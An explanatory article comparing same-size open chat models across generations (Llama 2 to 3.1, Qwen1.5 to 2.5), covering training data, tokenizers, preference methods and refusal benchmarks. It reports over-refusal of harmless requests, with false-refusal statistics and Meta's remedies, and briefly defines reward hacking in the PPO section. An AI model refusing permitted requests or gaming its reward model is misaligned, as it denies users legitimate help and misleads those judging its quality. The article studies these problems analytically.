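# Same-size comparisons across successive generations of open chat models

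## What is a same-size comparison, and what does it hold fixed?

In a same-size comparison, researchers give the same tests to chat models with roughly equal numbers of parameters and look for differences in behaviour. The models usually come from successive generations of one family. For instance, Meta released Llama 2 at 7 and 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 and 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion, while Alibaba kept a 7B and a 72B model through Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. All of these are open-weight models, which means the developer publishes the trained network and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Size strongly affects what a model can do, so keeping it constant removes one explanation for a difference in, say, how often two models refuse dangerous requests. Anything else the developer changed between releases could still be the cause.

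### From text to chat model

A language model is a large mathematical function that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its parameters are the numbers inside that function, which training gradually adjusts. An "8B" model has about eight billion of them. The pieces of text are called tokens and are usually words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Generations may use different tokenizers, so a trillion tokens may represent different amounts of text for different models.

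Training has two stages, and the first, pretraining, produces a base model. During pretraining the model learns to predict the next token in a large corpus of web pages, code and other documents, and its parameters are adjusted in response to its errors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on that family, describes the base model as having a rich understanding of language but not yet following instructions as an assistant would. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling deadline and the calendar properties of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, answers in two sentences.

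Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into a chat model. It normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which annotators write prompts and good answers, and the model practises next-token prediction on these examples. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, count errors only on the answer, not on the prompt. The model also learns refusals from ordinary examples at this stage. One of their annotators wrote a request for a brutal insult with swearing and answered it with a polite refusal. SFT gives the model a single answer to imitate, token by token. Preference training, as Lambert points out, works on whole responses and also shows the model which kinds of answer to avoid.

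### Four preference methods

A preference method starts with a prompt, two or more answers to it, and a judgment of which answer is better. Many developers first use these judgments to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Under the usual (Bradley-Terry) assumption, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's score is higher by 2, it is about 88%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenAI pipeline that became the template. It used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts, then a reward model trained on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

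Rejection sampling is the simplest use of a reward model. The current chat model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune on the highest-scoring answer, as in SFT. Touvron and colleagues measured the potential improvement as the gap between the best and median scores. That gap widens with more samples because the best score rises while the median stays the same.

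Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm raises the probability of whatever did better than expected. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected result, and the advantage is the actual result minus this estimate. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to prevent destructively large updates. For every action (in a chat model, every token), the algorithm divides the new probability by the old one and gives no credit for pushing this ratio outside a narrow range, e.g. 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the version with this limit, called clipping, averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without any limit on the updates, the average was −0.39.

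For chat models developers add a second brake. They subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before PPO:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and KL measures how far the probabilities of the model in training ($\pi_\theta$) have moved from those of the earlier, frozen model ($\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$). Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty stabilises training and reduces reward hacking, in which a model's answers get high scores from the reward model but low ratings from people.

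Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and with reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the same penalised objective, which has an exact mathematical solution. Rearranging that solution expresses the reward of an answer through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. When one compares two answers to the same prompt, the extra term cancels, and the following loss remains:

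$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the dispreferred one is $y_l$. Each fraction divides an answer's probability under the model being trained by its probability under the reference model, which is normally the SFT model. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability, $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is tied to the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset. When training starts, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model currently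 ranks in the wrong order get the most weight in parameter updates. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO keeps PPO's clipped updates but drops the value model, which is typically about as large as the chat model and takes substantial memory and compute to train alongside it. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers (64 in the original experiments). An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first two receive +1 and the others −1. A group in which all answers score the same contributes no preference signal.

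The methods also differ in where the answers come from. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, while PPO and GRPO train on answers the current model has just generated. *DeepSeekMath* reports a small test of this on a 1.3B model. Rejection sampling from the continually updated model clearly beat rejection sampling from the original SFT model on two mathematics benchmarks, and the advantage appeared late in training. Mathematics has checkable answers, though, so the result may not carry over to refusals.

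All four methods convert judgments into changes of probability, so the judgments determine whether a model becomes more cautious or more permissive. In the safety data of Touvron and colleagues, 18% of the pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, and the team excluded every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. The same algorithm, trained on pairs that reward frank answers to awkward questions, would instead make the model more permissive. A change from PPO to DPO between two generations is therefore weak evidence about refusal unless one also knows whether and how the data changed.

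### Two ways to fail

Safety tests of chat models count two kinds of error. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests models with 440 unsafe instructions in 44 categories. A response counts as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that helps with the request, even after an apology or an ethical warning. A response that says "Sure" but gives no useful content counts as a refusal.

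The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, that share vocabulary with dangerous ones.

A model can easily get a perfect score on either harmful compliance or false refusals by doing badly on the other. If it declines everything, its harmful compliance rate is zero, but it is what Röttger and colleagues call "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". They added 200 unsafe prompts as a check because a model that answers everything has no false refusals.

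False refusals and harmful compliance both need to be measured in less extreme models too. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, a collection of borderline prompts, the Indian model Airavata 7B refused 40.70% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of the toxic ones, while the figures for Qwen2.5 7B were 0.80% and 0.16%. These models come from many developers, and the quality of their safety training varies widely, which can hide a trade-off that each developer faces when tuning a model. Even so, the result shows that a model's harmful compliance can't be inferred from its false refusals.

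Al Hasan and Biswas sort responses into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers, so the harmful compliance rate is not 100% minus the refusal rate on harmful prompts. A model that responds to a hateful prompt by correcting its premise, for example, has neither refused nor complied harmfully.

### The comparison in symbols

Let $Y$ be a measured behaviour, such as the false refusal rate on a given test. It depends on the parameter count $N$, the number of pretraining tokens $D$, the content of the pretraining data $Q$ (taken here to include the tokenizer and small changes of architecture) and the post-training $P$:

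$$Y = f(N, D, Q, P)$$

A comparison of generation 1 with generation 2 at one size measures

$$\Delta Y = f(N, D_2, Q_2, P_2) - f(N, D_1, Q_1, P_1)$$

This is the effect of the whole change of recipe. The three causes are confounded because they changed together, so their separate effects cannot be calculated from $\Delta Y$ alone. Those effects may not be additive, since a preference method may work differently on a base model trained on more text. The comparison also requires the prompts, the settings and the judge (the person or program that labels the responses) to stay the same for both models.

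Holding $N$ fixed is itself approximate, as the step from 7B to 8B adds about a seventh. And it does not hold training effort fixed. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so twice the tokens at the same size means twice the compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the model Chinchilla, fitted the pretraining loss (the error in predicting text) as a function of size and tokens. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give the common form:

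$$L(N,D) = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + e$$

The Greek letters and $a$, $b$ and $e$ are constants fitted to experiments. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. With $N$ constant, extra tokens shrink only the middle term, so the loss levels off at a floor that more text of the same kind cannot lower.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the best ratio for a fixed training compute budget as about 20 tokens per parameter, or 160 billion tokens for an 8B model. That ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model after training. Small models take little compute to run, so developers train them far beyond it. Llama 2 7B, for example, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 286 per parameter. This is why the number of training tokens, $D$, can keep growing from one generation to the next while the number of parameters, $N$, stays the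 same. However, the formula describes how well a model predicts text and can't be used to forecast how refusals will change.

Comparing sizes within one generation does the reverse, varying $N$ while keeping the recipe roughly fixed. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of base models, a general capability score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the slope and intercept of the line differ between families. In their picture, models of different sizes from one generation lie on the same line, while models from different generations may lie on different lines. Their benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, programming and truthfulness, but not refusal.

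Comparing model sizes within a generation does not isolate the effect of size if training also differs. Touvron and colleagues drew rejection samples only from the 70B Llama 2 chat model and trained the smaller models on its answers. In PPO, they also set the drift penalty twice as high for the 7B and 13B models as for the larger ones.

A third design changes only the post-training. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, with a version of the same size and architecture that had been fine-tuned on human data. Their labellers preferred the tuned version 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The labellers were judging how well the models followed instructions, and tuning did not give the small model the large one's knowledge.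 But post-training had more effect on instruction-following than a hundredfold difference in size, so it is a serious candidate explanation whenever two generations of the same size behave differently.

| Comparison | Size N | Tokens D | Data Q | Post-training P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive generations at one size | roughly fixed | changes | changes | changes |
| Sizes within one generation | changes | usually fixed | fixed | similar, with exceptions |
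| One base model before and after tuning | fixed | fixed | fixed | changes |

### Why researchers use published models

Researchers could address confounding by training the models themselves and changing one thing at a time, but few can afford to. Touvron and colleagues report that pretraining took 184,320 GPU-hours for Llama 2 7B and 1,720,320 for the 70B model. On a single GPU, that would be about 21 and 196 years.

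An experiment on $D$, $Q$ and $P$ needs only four new pretraining runs, one for each combination of old or new token count and old or new data, because post-training can start from a finished base model. If the old count is Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens and the new one is Llama 3's roughly 15 trillion, the four runs at 7B would take about 3.1 million GPU-hours on the same hardware, by the $6ND$ rule. That is close to the 3.3 million Meta used to pretrain the entire Llama 2 family.

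Ruan and colleagues also note that most researchers in their field lack the compute to train a series of models from scratch, and that any one open family offers only three to five sizes. With published models, the developer bears the cost of training and also decides what changes from one generation to the next. The researcher still has to run the tests, but labelling the responses can take very little compute. The automated judge of Xie and colleagues takes about ten seconds on one GPU for a full pass over their benchmark.

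## What changed between Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1?

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. For Llama 3, it changed nearly everything in the Llama 2 recipe except the basic design of the network. For Llama 3.1, it kept the number of pretraining tokens about the same and reworked the post-training.

Meta documented the three generations unevenly. Touvron and colleagues describe Llama 2 at length. For the Llama 3 models released in April, there is only an announcement by Meta (2024) and a model card, the page of specifications that accompanies a download. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the long technical report that followed in July, gives results only for Llama 3.1, which it calls Llama 3. A study that cites this report for the training of the April models may therefore credit them with methods that Meta adopted only later.

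In the table, "undisclosed" marks what Meta's papers, cards and announcements leave out.

| | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Llama 3 (April 2024) | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released sizes | 7B, 13B, 70B | 8B, 70B | 8B, 70B, 405B |
| Pretraining tokens | 2T (1.8T in the 2024 report) | over 15T | about 15T |
| Filtering of unsafe text | none for toxicity | filters for sexual and other not-safe-for-work content; details undisclosed | adult sites and sites rated harmful removed |
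| Tokenizer vocabulary | 32,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Grouped-query attention | 70B only | all sizes | all sizes |
| Context length (tokens) | 4,096 | 8,192 | 128,000 |
| SFT data | 27,540 in-house examples, after a start on public data | public datasets plus human-annotated examples; number undisclosed | mostly synthetic; number undisclosed |
| Preference data | 1.4 million in-house comparisons, plus public ones | undisclosed | human comparisons; number undisclosed |
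| Preference method | rejection sampling, later followed by PPO | rejection sampling, PPO and DPO; order undisclosed | six rounds, each with rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| Safety data | adversarial prompts | undisclosed | adversarial and borderline prompts, tone guideline; amounts undisclosed |

Meta's model cards list over 10 million human-annotated examples for Llama 3 and over 25 million synthetic examples for Llama 3.1. Neither card divides its total between demonstrations and comparisons, so comparing these totals with Llama 2's 27,540 SFT examples doesn't show that SFT data grew several hundredfold.

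### Tokens and training compute

Meta's documents give different sizes for Llama 2's training data. Touvron and colleagues give 2 trillion tokens for every model size, while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 1.8 trillion without explaining the difference. The April announcement describes the Llama 3 dataset as seven times larger than Llama 2's, which fits 2 trillion (15 / 2 = 7.5) better than 1.8 trillion (15 / 1.8 = 8.3). The calculations here use 2 trillion. Using 1.8 trillion would make the growth factor about a ninth larger.

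By the $6ND$ rule, training took roughly this many arithmetic operations:

$$\text{Llama 2 7B:}\quad 6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 8 \times 10^{22}$$

$$\text{Llama 3 8B:}\quad 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7 \times 10^{23}$$

The rule is accurate enough for this purpose. For the 405B model, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, which matches Meta's published figure.

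Training compute thus grew between eight and nine times at the small size and 7.5 times at 70B, where it rose from about $8 \times 10^{23}$ to $6 \times 10^{24}$. Llama 3 8B therefore received nearly as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, and it comes close to that model in ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, Meta reports 45.7 for the Llama 2 7B base model, 66.6 for Llama 3 8B and 69.7 for Llama 2 70B. The two small models are roughly the same size, but their MMLU scores differ by almost as much as those of Llama 2 7B and 70B. If more capable models are better at telling a dangerous request from a harmless one that resembles it, their refusals could change even with the same safety training.

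Developers had reason to expect a gain from the additional tokens. The Llama 2 models' training loss was still falling when training ended. Meta reports that both Llama 3 sizes kept improving log-linearly up to 15 trillion tokens, meaning each doubling of the tokens brought a similar gain. The increase from 2 to 15 trillion is nearly three doublings. Meta's claim is about performance in general, and it published no equivalent curve for refusals or safety.

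### The tokenizer and the extra billion parameters

Token counts understate how much more text the newer models were trained on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, on a sample of English, the Llama 2 tokenizer averaged 3.17 characters per token and the new one 3.94. If those averages held for all the training data, Llama 2 was trained on about 6.3 trillion characters and Llama 3 on about 59 trillion, which is 9.3 times as much text from 7.5 times as many tokens. The true ratio is probably somewhat different, because code and other languages split differently from English. The averages also imply that the same English text needs about 20% fewer tokens, whereas the April announcement gave the reduction as "up to 15%". With a 15% reduction, Llama 3's training text would be 8.8 times as large as Llama 2's.

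The tokenizer also affects tests. If a researcher cuts off every response at 256 tokens, a Llama 3 model can fit in about a quarter more English text than a Llama 2 model. A judge may then see harmful detail, or a late reversal, that the shorter response would have left out.

The new vocabulary also explains much of the step from "7B" to "8B". Unrounded, the two models have 6.74 and 8.03 billion parameters, a difference of 1.29 billion. Each has an input table, which holds 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and an output table of the same dimensions, which converts the network's final state into a score for each possible next token. Their combined size is

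$$2 \times 32{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \approx 0.26 \text{ billion}$$

in Llama 2 7B and

$$2 \times 128{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \approx 1.05 \text{ billion}$$

in Llama 3 8B. The larger vocabulary thus accounts for about 0.8 of the 1.3 billion.

The other half billion is the net result of two larger changes. Meta widened the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, from 11,008 units to 14,336, adding 1.31 billion parameters over 32 layers. Grouped-query attention removed 0.81 billion. In the attention layers, where each position draws on earlier ones, Llama 2 7B has 32 heads, each with its own set of keys and values. In Llama 3 8B, four heads share each set, which leaves eight sets and reduces the memory the model needs while it generates text. Outside the vocabulary tables, the network grew by only 8%.

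The 70B models match even more closely. Llama 2 70B already had grouped-query attention, and the two generations have the same number of layers and the same widths, so the difference of about 1.6 billion parameters is entirely in the vocabulary tables. If extra capacity might explain a behavioural difference between the small models, researchers can check whether that difference also appears at 70B, where the size grew by about 2%.

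*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the gains mainly to better and more diverse data and to more training, and only a little to architecture. The paper doesn't separate these effects by training the new architecture on the old data, but the parameter arithmetic makes its conclusion plausible.

### What the models read

Almost 90% of the Llama 2 corpus was English, and another 8% had no identifiable language, partly because it included code. For Llama 3, Meta used four times as much code as for Llama 2, and over 5% of the corpus was non-English text in more than 30 languages. The Llama 3.1 mix was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Meta gave this breakdown by topic but did not publish a list of sources. *Welcome Llama 3*, a post by Hugging Face, which hosts the models, points out that outsiders can only guess how much careful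 curation contributed.

Touvron and colleagues deliberately left toxic text in the Llama 2 corpus, where a classifier gave about 0.2% of documents a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher. They wanted the base model to remain useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and argued that a model trained on such text needs fewer examples to learn safe behaviour in post-training. Meta reversed this approach for the next generation. The April announcement of Llama 3 mentions filters for not-safe-for-work content, and for Llama 3.1 the team removed domains that ranked as harmful under Meta's safety standards, as well as those known for adult content.

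Filtering harmful material out of the training data could make refusals more or less common. A model that has seen less of this material may have less to offer a user who asks for it, but by Touvron and colleagues' argument it would also need more safety examples to recognise the request. Meta does not report training the same model with and without the filter, and it introduced the filter along with 13 trillion more tokens and a new post-training pipeline.

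Meta also used Llama 2 to help select training text for Llama 3. The team gave Llama 2's chat model a description of good quality, had it assess web documents, and trained small, fast classifiers on its assessments. The selection of text for Llama 3 therefore depended partly on Llama 2's assessments of quality.

### From PPO to repeated rounds of DPO

Llama 2's chat models went through five successive versions of preference training. Up to the fourth, Touvron and colleagues used only rejection sampling. After that they ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampled model. They also trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single network had trouble learning both standards. PPO needs one score, and the team combined the two as follows:

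$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt carries a safety tag, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score. In annotated test data, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe responses. The tags marked prompts that might elicit an unsafe answer. On those prompts the helpfulness score did not count, so a vague refusal could score as high as a careful, useful answer if the safety model rated them equally. This may have contributed to Llama 2's reputation for refusing harmless requests, although Touvron and colleagues did not test that explanation.

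The April announcement of Llama 3 lists SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO as components of its post-training. The model card mentions only SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a broad label that is consistent with the longer list. Meta disclosed neither the order of the steps nor how much data each used. Interconnects' *Llama 3*, a newsletter article from the time of the release, notes that DPO was the only new method since Llama 2 and credits most of the improvement to cleaner data. Meta similarly says that some of its biggest gains in quality came from curating the prompts and repeatedly checking the annotators' work, which suggests that it would not rank the change of algorithm first either.

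PPO disappeared from the pipeline in Llama 3.1. Post-training ran in six rounds, and each round went through these steps:

1. Annotators write prompts, compare answers from two different models, and sometimes edit the better answer to improve it further.
2. The team trains a reward model on all comparisons collected so far.
3. The best current chat model writes 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks one (rejection sampling).
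4. SFT starts from the base model and uses the selected answers together with other data, much of it synthetic.
5. DPO trains the result on the newest comparisons.

Step 5 uses recent comparisons, so most of the answers being compared come from models similar to the one being trained. This makes DPO more like methods that train on the current model's own answers.

Meta's team had also tried PPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, they chose DPO because it needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer. The paper gives no scores for that comparison and doesn't report how the change in method affected refusals or safety.

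Llama 3.1 also modifies standard DPO. The standard loss depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so training can reduce it while both answers become less probable. To prevent this, Meta added a term, with weight 0.2, that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer probable. It also excluded formatting tokens from the loss after finding that including them could make a model repeat itself or stop abruptly.

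The teacher model for the smaller sizes also changed. Smaller Llama 2 models learned from the answers of a 70B model, while the 405B model helped improve the post-training of the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models, according to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024). The 405B model was still in training when the Llama 3 models came out in April. The detailed settings in the report describe the 405B model unless otherwise noted, so they are a less certain guide to the 8B and 70B models, the sizes researchers usually compare.

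### Borderline prompts, tone and safety data for each size

The safety training for Llama 2 concentrated on adversarial prompts. Annotators wrote prompts that combined a risk category, such as criminal activity or unqualified medical advice, with a style of attack, such as role play or a false premise. They then wrote a safe answer or chose the safest of several. Meta also used context distillation, which meant putting an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before an adversarial prompt, collecting the more cautious answer, and training the model to give that answer without the instruction. Using this technique on harmless prompts led to more false refusals, so Meta restricted it to adversarial ones and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

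Touvron and colleagues knew that safety training could make a model refuse harmless requests. They wrote 210 borderline prompts that look dangerous but are not, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of sweet. The model refused more of these prompts as they increased the share of safety data. But they describe the prompts only as a test set, and nothing in their account suggests that they trained the model to answer them.

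Meta added borderline prompts to the training data for Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes them as closely resembling adversarial prompts but paired with helpful responses. One example from Meta's benchmarks is a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend who always acts like the main character. A model trained only on adversarial prompts can learn to refuse whenever a word like "steal" or "bomb" appears. Borderline examples with the same words and a helpful answer discourage this and push the model to respond to what the user wants. Meta varied the ratio of adversarial to borderline examples, using relatively more borderline ones in the more difficult risk areas.

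It is unclear when Meta began using borderline prompts and tone guidelines. According to Meta's model card for Llama 3, released in April, improved fine-tuning made the models much less likely than Llama 2 to refuse harmless prompts, but the card does not describe the data. Borderline prompts and tone guidelines first appear in the Llama 3.1 card, under a heading on refusals and tone, where Meta describes them as continuing work "we started with Llama 3". Llama 3 may have used an early form of the same data or a different remedy. Either way, a fall in false refusals from Llama 2 to Llama 3 is not evidence for the method in the July report.

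Meta required all new safety data to follow the guideline on refusal tone. It revised older responses to match, using automatic rewriting and human editing, with a classifier to check the tone. Separately, the team limited the frequency of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" in the training data, because early versions apologised too much. A researcher who detects refusals by searching for such phrases could therefore count fewer refusals in Llama 3.1 even if the model declined just as often.

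Meta then applied the same lesson in preference training. This safety DPO uses pairs of answers to adversarial and borderline prompts. The better answer is the safe one for adversarial prompts and the helpful one for borderline prompts. Meta found that this worked especially well when the two answers in a pair were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers that defines a direction in a space with many dimensions. Texts with similar content point in similar directions, so nearly orthogonal answers have little in common. A full answer paired with a refusal meets this condition better than two refusals with slightly different wording, and it leaves less doubt about what the annotator preferred.

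Meta found that its 8B models needed a larger share of safety data than its 70B models to become about as safe. It trained both sizes on different mixtures of safety and helpfulness data, then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests (which Meta calls the violation rate) and how often it refused harmless ones. The 8B models had more difficulty keeping both rates low. Meta attributes this to larger models being better at telling adversarial from borderline prompts. Based on this finding, it prepared a different safety mix for each size. The evidence is a scatterplot from internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot rerun, and the text doesn't state the proportions of safety and helpfulness data.

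Within Llama 3.1, the 8B and 70B chat models differ in their safety data as well as their size. Meta adjusted the data to compensate for size, so similar scores would not show that size is irrelevant. The training changes from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 also differed by model size. If false refusals fell more at 70B than at 8B, one possible reason would be that the 70B model was trained on less safety data.

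### Do the Llama 3.1 base models continue from Llama 3?

Meta has not said whether it built the Llama 3.1 base models by training the April Llama 3 models further or by starting a new run. *Introducing Llama 3.1* describes "upgraded versions" of the 8B and 70B models, which could mean either. If Meta trained the April models further, Llama 3 and 3.1 share most of their pretraining, and differences between their chat models come mainly from post-training. If there were two independent runs of about 15 trillion tokens, their data could differ more. For the later Llama 3.3, a Meta representative confirmed that the base was still the same as 3.1, in reply to migtissera's question *Will you be releasing the base model?* on the model's download page.

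The specifications suggest, but don't establish, that Meta made the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models by training the Llama 3 models further. Meta reports 1.46 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.3 million for Llama 3 8B on the same type of hardware. At 70B, the total rose from 6.4 to 7.0 million. An increase of 9 to 12% is about what one might expect if the new total includes the old run plus a stage of training on long documents. (For the 405B model, the stage that extended the context to 128,000 tokens used about 800 billion tokens.) But a fresh run with a similar recipe could produce the same totals. The data cutoff stayed at December 2023 for the 70B model but moved from March to December 2023 for the 8B model, so the new 8B model must have been trained on at least some newer text.

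The base models' benchmark scores barely changed between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Across the eleven tests for which Meta reports both generations, scores rose by an average of 0.7 points at 8B and fell by an average of 0.3 at 70B. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B, the average gain on largely the same tests was 13.6 points. Similar scores show that two models are about equally able, but not that one was developed from the other.

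Stronger evidence comes from *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025), which subtracted the parameters of a base model from those of its chat version to find the change that post-training made to each one. It then added the changes from one generation to the base model of the other, without further training, and tested the resulting models on IFEval and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

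| Base model | Test | No post-training | Llama 3 changes | Llama 3.1 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 17.3 | 28.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | IFEval | 34.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

The hybrids work, which would be surprising if the two networks had been trained from different random starting points. Such networks usually arrange the same abilities differently among their parameters, so changes fitted to one would disrupt the other.

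Lin and colleagues also tested how close two models must be for fine-tuning changes to transfer between them. They fine-tuned five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, an openly documented model, on the same mathematics data. Adding the changes from a checkpoint midway through the final stage raised the finished base model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 65.5 to 77.1, slightly more than direct fine-tuning achieved. Adding the changes from the earliest checkpoint lowered it to 19.6. Transfer can thus fail even within a single run if the two points are far apart. The success with Llama therefore makes it likely that the 3.1 8B base model continues from the April model or from a late checkpoint of the same run. There is no such test for the 70B pair, so the only evidence there is the GPU-hours and the benchmark scores.

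In the same table, the MATH score rises from 28.8 to 50.3 between the two official chat models. Applying the new post-training changes to the old base model raises the score to 44.7, about three quarters of that gain, while applying the old changes to the new base model raises it only to 29.9. On IFEval, the new base model does better with either set of changes, and the old post-training beats the new. The share of the improvement that comes from post-training therefore depends on the behaviour measured. Lin and colleagues did not measure refusals, but anyone with the published models could test the same four combinations for them without training anything.

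## What changed between Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and do matched sizes continue?

Alibaba's Qwen family went through three generations in 2024, each with a 7B and a 72B chat model. Pretraining grew from about 3 trillion tokens to 7 trillion and then 18 trillion, and the preference methods changed each time. The Qwen team's release post for Qwen1.5, which launched in February, gives neither a token count nor the amount of fine-tuning data. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) later gave the 3 trillion figure, but for the whole generation rather than for each size. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) covers the third generation.

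| | Qwen1.5 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 3T | 7T (12T for the 0.5B model) | 18T |
| Role of earlier Qwen models in pretraining data | undisclosed | filtering and writing text | filtering, balancing and writing text |
| Attention | multi-head at launch | grouped-query, all sizes | grouped-query |
| SFT examples | undisclosed | over 500,000 | over 1 million |
| Preference data | undisclosed | human-ranked and synthetic pairs; number undisclosed | about 150,000 pairs for DPO |
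| Preference method | DPO and PPO; order undisclosed | offline DPO, then online DPO | offline DPO, then GRPO |
| Harmlessness training | undisclosed | safety examples, some based on written principles | harmlessness as a criterion for the reward model |
| Published safety test | none | 72B chat model only | reward models only |

### More text through the same tokenizer

A new tokenizer made token counts hard to compare between two Llama generations, but Qwen doesn't have this problem. Yang and colleagues kept the earlier models' tokenizer, and even Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,669 entries is only 23 larger than Qwen2's. A sixfold rise in tokens from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5 is therefore roughly a sixfold rise in text, apart from shifts in the mix of languages and code. By the $6ND$ rule, training compute at 7B rose from about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ and then $7.6 \times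 10^{23}$.

The label "7B" is approximate. Qwen2 7B has 7.6 billion parameters, with about 233 million in each of its 28 layers and 1.1 billion in its vocabulary tables. That makes it closer in size to Llama 3 8B than to Llama 2 7B. The attention design also changed within the series. The first Qwen1.5 models did not yet have grouped-query attention, according to the project's documentation (Qwen, 2024).

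Yang and colleagues tested the effect of more data by relaxing their quality threshold, which expanded the dataset from 7 to 12 trillion tokens. The model trained on the larger dataset was not significantly better, and they used the smaller one for every dense model except the 0.5B. The result shows that a token count can grow by 70% with little effect, but not that more good text would have been useless, because the added text had failed the original threshold. Elsewhere in the report, they attribute the gains of their two smallest chat models over Qwen1.5 mainly to more pretraining data, although the post-training had also changed.

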